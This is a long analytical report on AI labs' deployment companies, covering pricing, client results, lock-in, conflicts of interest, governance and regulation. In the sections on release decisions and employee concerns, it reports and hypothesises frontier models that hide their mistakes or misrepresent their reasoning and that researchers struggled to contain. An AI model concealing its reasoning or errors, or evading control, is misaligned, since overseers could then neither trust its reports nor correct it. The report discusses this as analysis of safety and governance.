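Siegel described an offer that a client turned down. The client was paying about a dollar per document, and Ode expected to cut that to about 8 cents. Ode proposed a flat fee plus a share of any savings from bringing the cost below 20 cents. According to Neely, the client refused because it believed Ode could reach its target and wanted to keep the savings.

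The offer wasn't especially greedy. On a million documents, the client would save $920,000 in total, but only $120,000 of that would come from cutting the cost below 20 cents per document. If Ode had asked for half of that $120,000, it would have received $60,000 on top of its flat fee, and the client would still have said no.

An outcome-based fee partly insures the client against failure, so it may appeal most to clients who doubt that the project will work or suspect that their staff won't use it. If so, a supplier that offers both fixed and outcome-based fees will tend to have outcome-based fees on its worst projects and fixed fees on its best. One refusal doesn't prove this pattern, but the pattern would help explain why Ode's share is below 10 percent even though its managers want more.

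The other difficulty is measuring the result. Entrust's *Outcome-Based Pricing* (2026) points out that the two sides have to agree on what counts as success, how to measure it and who checks the measurement. Siegel said that Ode may spend months building before there is anything to measure, that some customers barely use what they get, and that a team sometimes realises halfway through that it has been measuring the wrong thing.

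Ode handles this by settling the terms of a bonus after the client has signed, at the end of an exploratory phase in which it collects data. That seems sensible, because many companies don't know what a process costs them until someone measures it. Neely advises agreeing on the measure before building anything, and starting with a result that both sides can count within three months. Ode's method fits the first part of this advice if the exploratory phase comes before the building.

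The private equity owners' preferred measure is EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation). Some of Ode's managers had suggested investing in its clients, so that Ode would share in any rise in their value. According to Le Fil IA, Blackstone's teams rejected this and prefer bonuses, which usually depend on an EBITDA target for one division of the client's business. Private equity firms often value a company at a multiple of EBITDA, so at a multiple of ten, an extra $1 million a year adds $10 million to the sale price.

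EBITDA is easy to audit but depends on much more than the AI system. For example, a division might earn $20 million, with the bonus starting at $22 million. If Ode saved it $3 million but falling sales reduced earnings by $2 million, EBITDA would reach only $21 million and Ode would receive no bonus. In a good year, Ode could earn the bonus even if its system had no effect. Blackstone's own companies have not yet changed how they pay, despite the firm's stated preference.

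Hyde, a smaller competitor, has gone further. It sends two engineers to a customer for about four weeks and charges a recurring fee for its platform. Almost half of its contracted revenue depends on results, such as targets for car sales. Car sales are easy to count, but a dealer can also increase them by cutting prices. Hyde's backers include the venture arm of Bain Capital, one of DeployCo's lead investors.

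### BBVA's credit-risk tool

The Spanish bank BBVA had been trying for months to build a credit-risk tool before an engineer from OpenAI's in-house team helped. 赵 reports that Fran Martínez López, the bank's head of risk transformation, told the Wall Street Journal that the tool's accuracy then rose from under 60 percent to 80 percent.

The engineer brought a different design, in which some AI agents check the work of others. For example, one agent might write that a borrower's debts have fallen for three years, and a second might check that sentence against the accounts and send it back if they don't support it. This can work even when both agents use the same model, because checking one claim against one document is easier than writing a whole assessment.

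The share of wrong answers therefore fell from more than 40 percent to 20 percent. That is a large improvement, but the published account doesn't explain what counts as a correct answer. A wrong date in a summary matters much less than a wrong estimate of whether a company can repay a loan. A tool like this may save hours for an analyst who checks its answers, but letting it approve loans by itself would be dangerous.

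It is also hard to know how much of the gain came from the engineer. BBVA had no second team working on the same tool without the engineer's help. Its own staff might eventually have found a better design, and OpenAI's models may have improved during the project. In a fairer test, analysts would grade answers from the old and new designs about the same borrowers, without knowing which design produced each answer.

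The figures come from the customer, which usually makes them more reliable than a supplier's. But BBVA has invested in DeployCo and gains if other companies hire it, though the gain would be tiny for a bank of BBVA's size. Martínez López's own interest in presenting the project as a success is probably a bigger source of bias.

### LogicGate's faster onboarding

LogicGate sells software that companies use to manage risk and compliance. New customers wait while LogicGate's staff set the software up for each customer's rules and approvals. For a fixed fee of a few million dollars, Ode built an agent to speed up this setup, and Le Fil IA reports that the wait fell from 120 days to 90 or fewer. LogicGate owns the agent outright and sells it to other companies, with a public launch planned for the end of November.

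Le Fil IA doesn't name its source for these figures, which presumably only LogicGate and Ode would have. The two companies announced the project in August in *Ode with Anthropic and LogicGate Announce Partnership to Scale Expert-Led Client Outcomes*, a press release that explained the project's purpose but gave no fee or target.

This result also lacked a comparison group, so the improvement may have other explanations. *Config Newton the World’s First Agentic GRC Engineer*, on LogicGate's website, gives the usual set-up time as 30 to 150 days. With a range that wide, the average could fall by a month if LogicGate happened to sign simpler customers that quarter.

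The same page advertises Config Newton, an agent that LogicGate's staff already use to set up customers' software. LogicGate estimates that it saves about 25 percent of the time this takes, which matches the fall from 120 days to 90. Config Newton runs on ChatGPT 5.2, an OpenAI model, but according to the press release, Ode's work used Anthropic's models. The published descriptions don't establish whether Config Newton is the agent Ode built. If it is, a company part-owned by Anthropic has built a product that runs on OpenAI's model. If they are separate agents, it is hard to tell which one shortened the wait.

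Suppose LogicGate paid a fee of $3 million and signs 100 customers a year, each paying $100,000 a year from the day their software is ready. Starting 30 days earlier would bring in about $8,200 more from each customer, or $820,000 a year in total. On these invented numbers, LogicGate would need more than three and a half years to recover the fee from faster starts alone. Its staff would presumably save time as well, but the right to sell the agent to others may be what justifies the price.

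### When a lab would accept a loss

The investment firm Activant Capital argues in *Forward Deployed Lock-In* (2026) that the labs' deployment companies don't need to make a profit. It gives the example of an engineer who costs $400,000 a year and brings in a hypothetical $5 million or more a year in model usage. At the assumed profit margins of 50 to 70 percent, that usage earns the lab at least $2.5 million a year, so it hardly matters what the customer pays for the engineering.

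A less spectacular project is more informative. The figures below are illustrative, except for the engineer's cost and the margin, which are in line with Activant's.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fee the customer pays | $400,000 |
| Three engineers for six months | $600,000 |
| Loss on the engineering | $200,000 |
| Customer's later spending on the model | $40,000 a month |
| Lab's profit on that spending, at 60 percent | $24,000 a month |
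| Time to recover the loss | a little over 8 months |
| Overall profit after three years of use | $664,000 |

The lab could even do the work for free and recover its $600,000 in 25 months. In general, it comes out ahead if

fee + (extra monthly spending × profit margin × months of use) > cost of the engineers

The payback time depends most on how much of the spending is extra. If this customer would have spent $30,000 a month on the lab's models anyway, the engineers added only $10,000 a month, which is worth $6,000 to the lab. Recovering the $200,000 would then take almost three years. It also depends on staff using the system, and in Siegel's experience some customers barely do.

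Activant's $5 million a year is possible for a very large customer but probably not typical. At 8 cents each, a million documents a year bring in at most $80,000, and a customer would have to process more than 62 million to spend $5 million. Each engineering improvement that makes a document cheaper to process also reduces the lab's revenue from the model.

Who takes the loss depends on who owns the unit. If Anthropic holds 20 percent of Ode, as its reported investment would suggest, it bears $40,000 of this project's $200,000 loss but keeps all the later profit on Claude. Ode's other owners would bear the remaining $160,000 and get nothing back unless they owned the customer, so they would be foolish to approve many such projects. A fee of a few million dollars for one agent also doesn't look underpriced.

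Activant's argument fits DeployCo better, because OpenAI controls DeployCo and earns the revenue from usage. The other investors' tolerance for losses on individual projects probably depends on whether OpenAI has promised to cover any shortfall in their minimum return. They can accept such losses if it has, but if only DeployCo owes them the money, each loss makes them less likely to receive it.

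### Can customers leave?

Activant argues more broadly that the labs want to become difficult to remove before their models become interchangeable. When a customer's own developer builds something on Claude's API, the purchasing department can drop it when the contract ends. It is much harder to drop a system that outside engineers have spent 18 months building into the company's main work, with staff retrained and jobs reorganised around it. Activant warns that some buyers could spend 2028 removing such systems.

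Much of this is right. Hospitals, for example, often put up with bad records software for a long time to avoid replacing it. But Activant doesn't distinguish dependence on a system from dependence on the model inside it. A company can rely heavily on an invoice-checking system and still be free to change its model.

Switching models takes some work because engineers tune their instructions to how one model behaves. Suppose the customer in the table above could save $10,000 a month with a rival's model, but two engineers would have to spend a month adjusting the system and rerunning its tests, at a cost of about $67,000. The customer would recover this in about seven months. The evals that deployment engineers write at the start of a project make the switch easier because they show straight away where the new model does worse.

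Ode's contracts also make it easier for clients to leave. A client that owns its code can hire another firm to change it, and Ode's engineers will use rival models when Claude doesn't suit the job. According to LogicGate's help pages, its AI features send requests to OpenAI's API, so hiring Ode, Anthropic's deployment company, didn't commit LogicGate to Claude.

Owning the code isn't enough, though. If nobody who works for the customer understands it, the customer must in practice either rehire the people who wrote it or start again. This is a good reason for a customer to have its own engineers work on the project from the beginning, even if they slow it down.

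Anthropic's in-house team sets stricter terms for customers than the company Anthropic co-owns. Its engineers want to keep ownership of the software they design for customers and license it to them, but Le Fil IA reports that some companies have refused. A licence would let Anthropic reuse the work elsewhere, much as Palantir did, but the customer would have to keep paying for the system or replace it. The refusals suggest that at least some buyers see the danger Activant describes and can negotiate to avoid it.

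Activant recommends paying more for systems that work with any model. It is an investor, and its disclaimer leaves open whether it owns shares in the companies it mentions, some of which sell such systems. The advice is still reasonable for a bank or a government that might have to stop using an American lab. A small manufacturer with one workflow probably only needs to own its code and keep its tests.

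### Competing with the consultants

When Anthropic announced its venture in May, Fortune (2026) wrote that the venture put the company in direct competition with the world's largest consulting firms. Siegel's account of one project supports this. Ode took over work that another firm had staffed with more than 30 people, while for a long time Ode's own teams consisted of two engineers and a part-time product manager.

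Siegel has an incentive to favour that comparison, as Neely notes, and the 30 people may have had a wider job. But a consultancy that bills for 30 people loses a lot of revenue if a team of three takes over the work, even if it has a friendly partnership with Anthropic.

Consultancies have started to copy the labs. According to PYMNTS's *AI Firms Send Engineers to Rescue Enterprise Pilots*, EY created FDE roles in Britain and Ireland in April, and BCG gave the title to engineers in its technology unit, BCG X. Smaller firms want the work too. In *Forward deployed engineers* (Nazarova, 2026), the consultancy Evil Martians recommends that companies rent engineers for their first deployments before hiring any. Evil Martians rents out such engineers, so it has a commercial interest in this advice.

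Activant thinks the labs have an advantage no independent firm can match, because a lab could sell its models to its own deployment company at cost. Nobody has shown that either lab does this. Even if one did, the saving would be limited, because in the illustrative project above the engineers cost $600,000 and the models they use while building would probably cost far less.

Activant also wrote on 16 June that neither lab had expanded its partner programme or leaned harder on the big consultancies, but OpenAI had announced $150 million for partners two days earlier. Both labs are plainly doing both at once, and it is unclear whether they can continue.

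They probably can with the largest consultancies, at least for now. Ode has fewer than 200 engineers and mostly sells to mid-sized companies, so it can't take much business from Accenture. Large customers also buy services from consultancies that the labs don't offer, such as help with reorganising thousands of jobs. Vikas Taneja, who manages BCG's alliances, told the Journal that consultants are most useful for the wider changes an organisation has to make around the technology.

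The smaller partners have more to worry about. A firm of 100 people that installs Claude for regional manufacturers sells nearly the same service as Ode to the same customers, without Anthropic's name or Blackstone's introductions. It can offer a lower price or experience with a particular industry. It also has some protection because Ode can't serve everyone who asks.

### Are there enough engineers?

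The shortage of engineers is the main obstacle to Ode's growth, according to Le Fil IA. American employers posted more than 7,300 FDE jobs in the first nine months of 2026, by Nazarova's figures. Demand for the services also seems strong, though the evidence comes from people who sell them. Parekh reports that Ode's chief executive calls its pipeline of customers immense. Hyde's chief executive says demand for its services has roughly doubled each month for three months.

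Job postings are weak evidence of a shortage, because many employers have renamed old jobs and 7,300 postings is a small number in a country with well over a million software developers. Employers seem to be short of people with a particular mix of skills. Val Henderson, who runs Caylent, a consultancy that works with Anthropic and AWS, describes an FDE as someone who combines strong engineering, fluency with AI and an ability to deal with customers. Plenty of developers are strong engineers, but fewer have spent much time building agents, and many chose programming partly to avoid dealing with customers.

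The shortage should ease because companies can train people for this work. Haranas (2026), in *AWS Star Caylent’s FDE Push Drives Millions In AI ROI*, reported that Caylent already had 125 FDEs in October and that Henderson expected about a third of its staff to fit the role within a year. Henderson also acknowledged that it is easy to "slap an FDE title on this person". If Anthropic's academy meets its target of 10,000 engineers, it will train more people than were needed to fill all of those American job postings, but not all of them will be able to run a project alone after a course of a few months.

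Smaller projects would let the existing engineers serve more customers. Two Hyde engineers who spend four weeks with each customer could finish about 12 projects a year, or six per engineer. Three engineers working on six-month projects finish two a year, or less than one each. The short projects are presumably simpler, and Hyde can do them quickly because it brings its own platform. A company whose records sit in five old systems will still need a six-month project.

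AI may also reduce the number of engineers a project needs. If Siegel's comparison is even roughly fair, a small team with Claude Code can now do what used to take ten times as many people. The engineers would then spend most of their time on interviews, permissions and arguments about what to measure, because coding tools speed up these tasks much less. These tasks also depend most on experience, so a shortage of senior people could limit the deployment companies' growth for some years after junior engineers become easy to find.

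## Late 2026: conflicts of interest, safety decisions and legal responsibility

Blackstone owns Chamberlain, the garage door company, and part of Ode, whose engineers work at Chamberlain. TPG owns Conservice, the utility-bill company, and leads DeployCo's outside investors. Each firm therefore has a stake in both the customer and the supplier. Private equity firms mostly invest other people's money, and the people who own the customer through one fund may not own the supplier through another. Overcharging the customer could then benefit one fund's investors at the expense of the other's, whereas someone who owned all of both companies would gain nothing from it.

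Suppose one of a firm's funds owns 60 percent of a manufacturer, another owns 20 percent of Ode, and the manufacturer pays Ode $1 million more than the work is worth. The first fund loses $600,000, the manufacturer's other owners lose $400,000, and the second fund gains at most $200,000. The firm's investors are worse off overall, so simple overcharging is probably rare. But if Ode's owners expect to sell it soon, the extra revenue could also raise the sale price. A buyer who valued Ode at five times its yearly revenue would pay $5 million more, and the second fund would gain $1 million. The firm would then have a reason to have the manufacturer buy work from Ode that it didn't need.

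This could hurt the manufacturer's minority shareholders and lenders, and the first fund's investors, which are often pension funds. American law gives them some protection. A private equity firm owes a duty to each fund it manages and has to disclose conflicts between them, and many firms ask a committee of a fund's investors to approve such deals. The Securities and Exchange Commission wrote stricter disclosure rules in 2023, but a federal appeals court overturned them in June 2024.

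OpenAI advertises its investors' portfolio companies as an advantage of DeployCo and has published no rules for contracts with them. Ode's owners haven't published any either. TPG may have less reason than Blackstone to favour the supplier, because if OpenAI guarantees TPG's minimum return, overcharging Conservice would not raise that minimum.

Investors in Ode own about half of its clients. The independent clients face a different risk, because they may compete with companies that Blackstone or Hellman & Friedman owns. If a home-camera maker that competes with Chamberlain hired Ode, it would show its costs and plans to Ode's engineers, and Chamberlain's owner also owns part of Ode. An ordinary confidentiality agreement should stop Ode from passing this information on, and separate teams would help. These customers should ask for both in writing.

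The consultancies that invested in DeployCo have a conflict of interest too. McKinsey and Bain & Company advise executives on how to use AI, which can include advice on which firms to hire. Their stakes are public, but a client's managers may not know about them unless the consultants mention them.

### Goldman Sachs and the Anthropic share sale

Goldman Sachs invested in both Ode and DeployCo. Anthropic also lists the bank first among its underwriters, the banks that sell its new shares to investors. The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50, above the offer price of $83 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

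Underwriting fees give banks a stronger reason to describe Anthropic too favourably to people buying its shares than a stake in Ode does. If the banks charged even 1 percent, they would have shared $813 million, more than five times what Goldman reportedly put into Ode. Investors already know that underwriters earn money by selling shares. Goldman's stake in Ode adds little to that incentive, and its stake in DeployCo, a competitor, slightly offsets it.

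Confidential information is the more serious problem, because underwriters examine a company's contracts and forecasts before a share sale. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year. A list of these customers would be very useful to DeployCo, which Goldman partly owns.

American brokers must have procedures to prevent the misuse of such information, and large banks keep their investing and underwriting staff apart. Goldman's asset management arm published the same press release about the new company as GIC, which suggests that this arm made the investment in Ode. There is no public sign that information passed between Goldman's investing and underwriting staff, but outsiders can't inspect the barriers at Goldman or any other bank.

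Overlapping roles are common in this industry. Fried also reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and compete with it. These relationships involve far more money than Ode does.

### What the engineers see

An engineer inside a customer's organisation sees much more than the documents the software sends to a model. *Frontier Labs’ FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Ode's engineers are mapping how auditors work at the accounting firms Citrin Cooperman and Baker Tilly so that AI agents can take over some of the steps. Auditors' files contain the private accounts of other companies, which never hired Ode. Chamberlain expects to put three million of its face-recognising cameras on homes this year, and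 neighbours who walk past them will have no contract with any of the companies involved.

Customers mostly ask whether a lab will train its models on their data. 鲍 reports in *Palantir喊出“忍无可忍”的背后* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both rule out training on business customers' data, though an OpenAI customer can choose to allow it.

Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time of Parekh's article. It does this to catch attackers who split a harmful task into many requests that each look innocent. If the physician network used one of these models, patients' notes could stay on Anthropic's servers for a month.

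Anthropic conceded in its risk report that the rule would be unpopular and commercially risky. It may have been right, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists Fable's data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

OpenAI is trying to avoid the same trade-off. In August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to spot misuse across related requests without keeping the requests. Customers' data would stay on computers they control or be encrypted with keys they hold, and OpenAI would receive only narrow safety signals. This is clearly better for customers if it catches attacks as well as monitoring based on stored logs does, but a preview can't show whether it will.

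Rules about training and storage don't cover what an engineer remembers. Someone who has seen the pricing rules of five distributors will build a better system for the sixth, even without copying any code. Some of this knowledge is ordinary professional experience, but some may be a trade secret. The contract has to separate the two, which is hard because the customer is partly paying for the supplier's knowledge of similar companies.

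Some people on Ode's teams work for Anthropic and may later return to working with Anthropic's own customers. A customer's confidentiality agreement with Ode might not bind them or Anthropic, so it should name both companies. The agreement should also specify who may keep copies of the evals that engineers write, since these can contain real records. DeployCo's customers need the same terms for engineers on loan from OpenAI.

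### Karp's warning

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, thinks these protections are inadequate. In a television interview in early July 2026, he said that "something has gone completely wrong" between AI labs and their customers, and that companies were angry about paying for AI use that created no value. A week later Palantir published a white paper with 15 steps that companies and governments could take to protect themselves, according to *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI* (2026). The main charge, as Parekh summarises it, is that the labs are collecting their customers' data and know-how and will eventually compete with them.

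Others have made similar arguments. David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House, said that Claude Code, Claude Legal, Claude Security and Claude Science each entered a market already served by companies that had built on Anthropic's models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubts that a company can keep its value if it only consumes someone else's model.

Sacks is right that Anthropic has entered its customers' markets, but it didn't need their secrets to do so. Anyone can see that lawyers and programmers pay for AI tools. A lab also knows how much each customer spends, so even if it promises not to train on their data, its managers can see which kinds of business are growing and therefore which markets to consider. An engineer who had spent six months inside a legal software company could tell them how to build the product. The warning therefore applies more strongly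 to deployment units than to an ordinary API, although nobody has produced a case of a unit passing a customer's methods to a lab's product team.

Karp also has something to sell, since Palantir provides software that sits between a company and the models it uses. He has admitted that he isn't neutral, and an unnamed person at one of the labs dismissed his complaints as self-interested. For years Palantir moved useful parts of its customers' systems into its shared platform, so a company that hired it for protection would face some of the same questions. The advice could still be right, and a bank should probably ask Palantir, Ode and DeployCo for the same terms.

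### Could a deployment unit influence a release?

A release decision is a lab's formal judgment, after safety testing, on whether to make a model available and to whom. Deployment companies have no vote in it. But OpenAI tells DeployCo's customers that its engineers will design for future capabilities, and a customer who has paid for such a design will want the model that has them to be released.

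Suppose DeployCo plans a bank's system around a model that OpenAI expects to release in March. In February, OpenAI's safety staff find that the model sometimes hides its mistakes, and they want to delay the release by three months. The bank would have to wait, or DeployCo's engineers would have to write workarounds at DeployCo's expense. Over those months, the minimum return reportedly due to DeployCo's investors would grow by about $175 million, and DeployCo would have less income to cover it. DeployCo's managers might then ask an OpenAI executive whether the problem is really so serious.

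The conflict of interest could matter even if the executive never overruled anyone. A company can shorten a test, accept a warning instead of a fix, or count a borderline result as a pass. The pressure might be hard to detect afterwards, because each of these decisions can also be reasonable.

The same engineers could also push for more caution. They see models fail on real invoices and old software in ways a lab's own tests might miss. If a new model starts approving bills it should have flagged, the engineer on site may be the first to notice and will have to explain it to an angry customer. Under a fixed fee, the deployment company also pays for the repairs. Customers with a working system may not be in a hurry for the next model, since someone has to rerun all the tests when it arrives.

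It is hard to know which effect is stronger. Commercial pressure is likely to be greater before a release, when customers are waiting, while most evidence of failures will arrive afterwards. A lab could improve the balance by letting deployment engineers test models early and send their findings to the safety team without going through the people responsible for sales.

Ode accounts for little of the commercial pressure on Anthropic. The $1.5 billion that Ode's owners committed equals about eight days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If commercial pressure ever leads Anthropic to release a model too early, that pressure will probably come from its funding needs and its competitors.

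There is no public case of a deployment unit changing a release decision in either direction. The closest precedent is Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India, which bypassed the joint safety board, but Microsoft was a distributor rather than a deployment unit. In August 2026, three months after DeployCo's launch, OpenAI paused some training of new models because of safety concerns. Its commitments to DeployCo's investors didn't prevent that pause, but pausing training is easier to accept than withholding a finished model that customers expect.

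### Employees who doubt that models are safe to release

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both labs no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people who described the debates said that researchers had struggled to contain or control these models in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

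Researchers and other employees with direct knowledge of the models told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. This is good evidence that staff feel commercial pressure, because so many people described it. But their fears concern profits in general, and don't show that DeployCo or Ode causes any of it.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more security work. Anthropic has already accepted that delay, but the other statements are promises about future behaviour.

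Mills reports that some people think the labs should keep their strongest models in-house and let outsiders use them only through particular products, for example in business, science or mathematics. This could make deployment units much more important. Somebody would have to install those products and monitor how customers used them, and a lab's own deployment engineers would be obvious candidates. Their access to the models would be very valuable if no consultancy could offer the same.

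DeployCo's investors might then prefer a restricted release to a general one. A restricted release could improve safety, because trained engineers would supervise the few customers and could report problems quickly. But the lab would also be choosing which companies got the best model, and its investors own many of the companies that might want it. Neither lab has announced such a plan for its deployment company.

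### The models that Anthropic had to withdraw

In June 2026 the American government made the decision instead. The Commerce Department issued an export-control order on 12 June, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

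About five weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced the company that became Ode. Its powerful investors gave it no way to keep the models available, at least none that worked before the end of the month. There are no published accounts of what happened to its customers during those 18 days.

An invoice system built on Fable 5 would have had to switch to another model or stop. Its owner could have switched quickly if the engineers had already tested the system with an older Claude model or a rival lab's model. Ode's willingness to use other labs' models would have helped. Maintaining a fallback model costs money, but the June order shows that a customer can lose a model even when neither the lab nor the deployment company has done anything wrong. Contracts should specify who pays for the switch and whether a government order excuses the supplier from its deadlines.

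### How far each lab's board can reach

OpenAI has formal authority over DeployCo. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, which controls DeployCo. If the directors thought DeployCo was taking dangerous work, they could order it to stop.

Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025 on terms that add two protections. First, the Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, and it oversees the safety practices of companies that OpenAI controls, which should include DeployCo. Second, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security, so a director can't lawfully vote to release a risky model on the grounds that DeployCo owes its investors money.

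These rules are strong, but they apply at board level. Although a committee of directors can review a new model before its release, it can't review every hospital system that DeployCo installs. It will usually depend on managers to report problems, and the managers who prepare its evidence may feel pressure that the directors don't.

DeployCo is a limited liability company, which is also a more flexible legal form than its parent's. Its owners can agree to reduce or remove the duties its managers would otherwise owe them, and to give investors vetoes over particular decisions.

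Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Members of the public can buy Class A shares, which together never carry more than 49.9 percent.

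*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains what happens when the founders disagree or leave. If most of them can't agree, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company. The trust's power has no end date. The trust has five seats, one of them empty, and its current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve.

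This protects Anthropic's release decisions from shareholders' votes. Blackstone couldn't force an early release to help Ode, however many Class A shares it bought. The founders still have their own financial interests. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, though they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity.

The trust's power is also indirect. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, and he regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since the trustees mainly choose directors.

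None of these arrangements extend to Ode in the way that OpenAI's extend to DeployCo. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This duty covers what Anthropic does with its shares in Ode, the engineers it lends and the models it supplies, but it doesn't bind Ode's other owners or its managers. If Anthropic holds around a fifth of the votes, the other owners could outvote it when its directors object to a project.

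Anthropic would still control the model, because anyone who uses Claude has to accept Anthropic's usage rules, whether or not Ode built the system. But Anthropic lacks the final say over matters those rules don't settle, such as whether a hospital should have one person or two checking the software's work.

### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Despite its name, a deployment company will often be a provider under the Act, and its customer will usually be the deployer.

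The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for assessing whether a person should get a loan. The provider of such a system has to manage its risks, document how it works, design it for human oversight and check before launch that it meets the Act's requirements. A deployer has to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. BBVA's credit-risk tool probably isn't in this category if it assesses only companies, because the rule covers credit for individuals.

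The table shows how the roles would normally fall for a consumer loan system in Europe.

| What happens | Provider of the system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| DeployCo supplies a finished system under its own name | DeployCo | The bank |
| The bank commissions a system and launches it under the bank's name | The bank | The bank |
| The bank turns a general document assistant into a loan-scoring tool | The bank | The bank |
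| The bank sells its system to other banks under its own name | The bank | The other banks |

Le Fil IA reported that most of Ode's clients own their software. However, a European client that put its name on a high-risk system would probably also become the provider, with duties it may have expected Ode to carry.

A company also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that version, but it must still supply the information and technical help the new provider needs, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A contract between them can settle who does the work and who pays, but it can't remove the new provider's duties to the authorities.

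The lab has separate duties as the provider of the underlying general model. It must document the model for companies that build on it and, for the most powerful models, assess and reduce serious risks. Fine-tuning rarely shifts these duties to someone else, because under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, it would usually have to use more than a third of the computing power that trained the original model. A deployment engineer who trains a model on a few thousand insurance claims would use a tiny fraction of that.

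The duties for general models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The duties for high-risk uses such as loan scoring were due in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that now launches a loan system has time to prepare, but it should still settle the roles in its contract because it will probably want to change the system later.

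The Act punishes companies but doesn't compensate the people they harm. The EU's new product liability rules, which treat software as a product, will let people injured by defective software claim compensation from its maker. The maker can't avoid this liability through a contract with the customer. The rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. They don't cover purely financial losses, so someone wrongly refused a loan would need another legal basis for a claim.

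### California's law and affiliated companies

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, concerns much larger dangers. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest of these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state and publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

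The law treats a developer as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. DeployCo's revenue would count towards OpenAI's total, but Ode's would count towards Anthropic's only if Anthropic controlled it. Both labs are far above the limit by themselves, so this makes no practical difference at present.

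DeployCo would take on a developer's duties only if it trained a frontier model. Being an affiliate isn't enough, and neither is light fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, so the duties stay with OpenAI. This leaves a small gap in whistleblower protection, because the law's special protections cover a developer's employees who work on catastrophic risks. A DeployCo engineer who saw a model behave alarmingly at a customer's site would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

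The law also affects early access. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, unless the purpose is mainly development or evaluation. OpenAI would probably have to publish the report before letting DeployCo run an unreleased model in a customer's daily work. It is less clear whether DeployCo itself counts as a third party when only its own engineers use the model.

### Who pays when a custom system fails

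Most failures will be much smaller than those SB 53 covers, and contracts and ordinary negligence law will determine who pays. Suppose the physician network's system sends 300 patients' records to the wrong insurer. The network would have to notify the patients under American health privacy law. If Ode built the system and handled the records, it would also have duties under that law. A California law that took effect in January 2026 would prevent either of them from defending a negligence claim there by arguing that the AI acted by itself.

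The contract then divides the cost. Software suppliers usually limit what they will pay, often to the fees from the past year. If the project cost $600,000 and the mistake cost $3 million, such a limit would leave the network to pay $2.4 million. The network could ask for a higher limit for privacy breaches, or for proof that Ode has insurance. A customer with one small project won't have much bargaining power, though a portfolio company might get help from its owner's lawyers.

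A separate company also gives a lab some protection from liability. The lab is responsible as the employer if an in-house engineer makes the mistake, but if DeployCo or Ode makes it, the owners normally lose no more than they have invested. If the standard terms of Anthropic's partner network apply to Ode, it would also have to defend Anthropic against the patients' claims.

That protection is weaker if the lab's own staff did the work, because the network's terms make an exception for harm that Anthropic directly caused. If an Anthropic engineer on Ode's team had written the faulty connection to the insurer, Ode could argue that Anthropic should pay, and Anthropic could reply that Ode's managers were directing the engineer.
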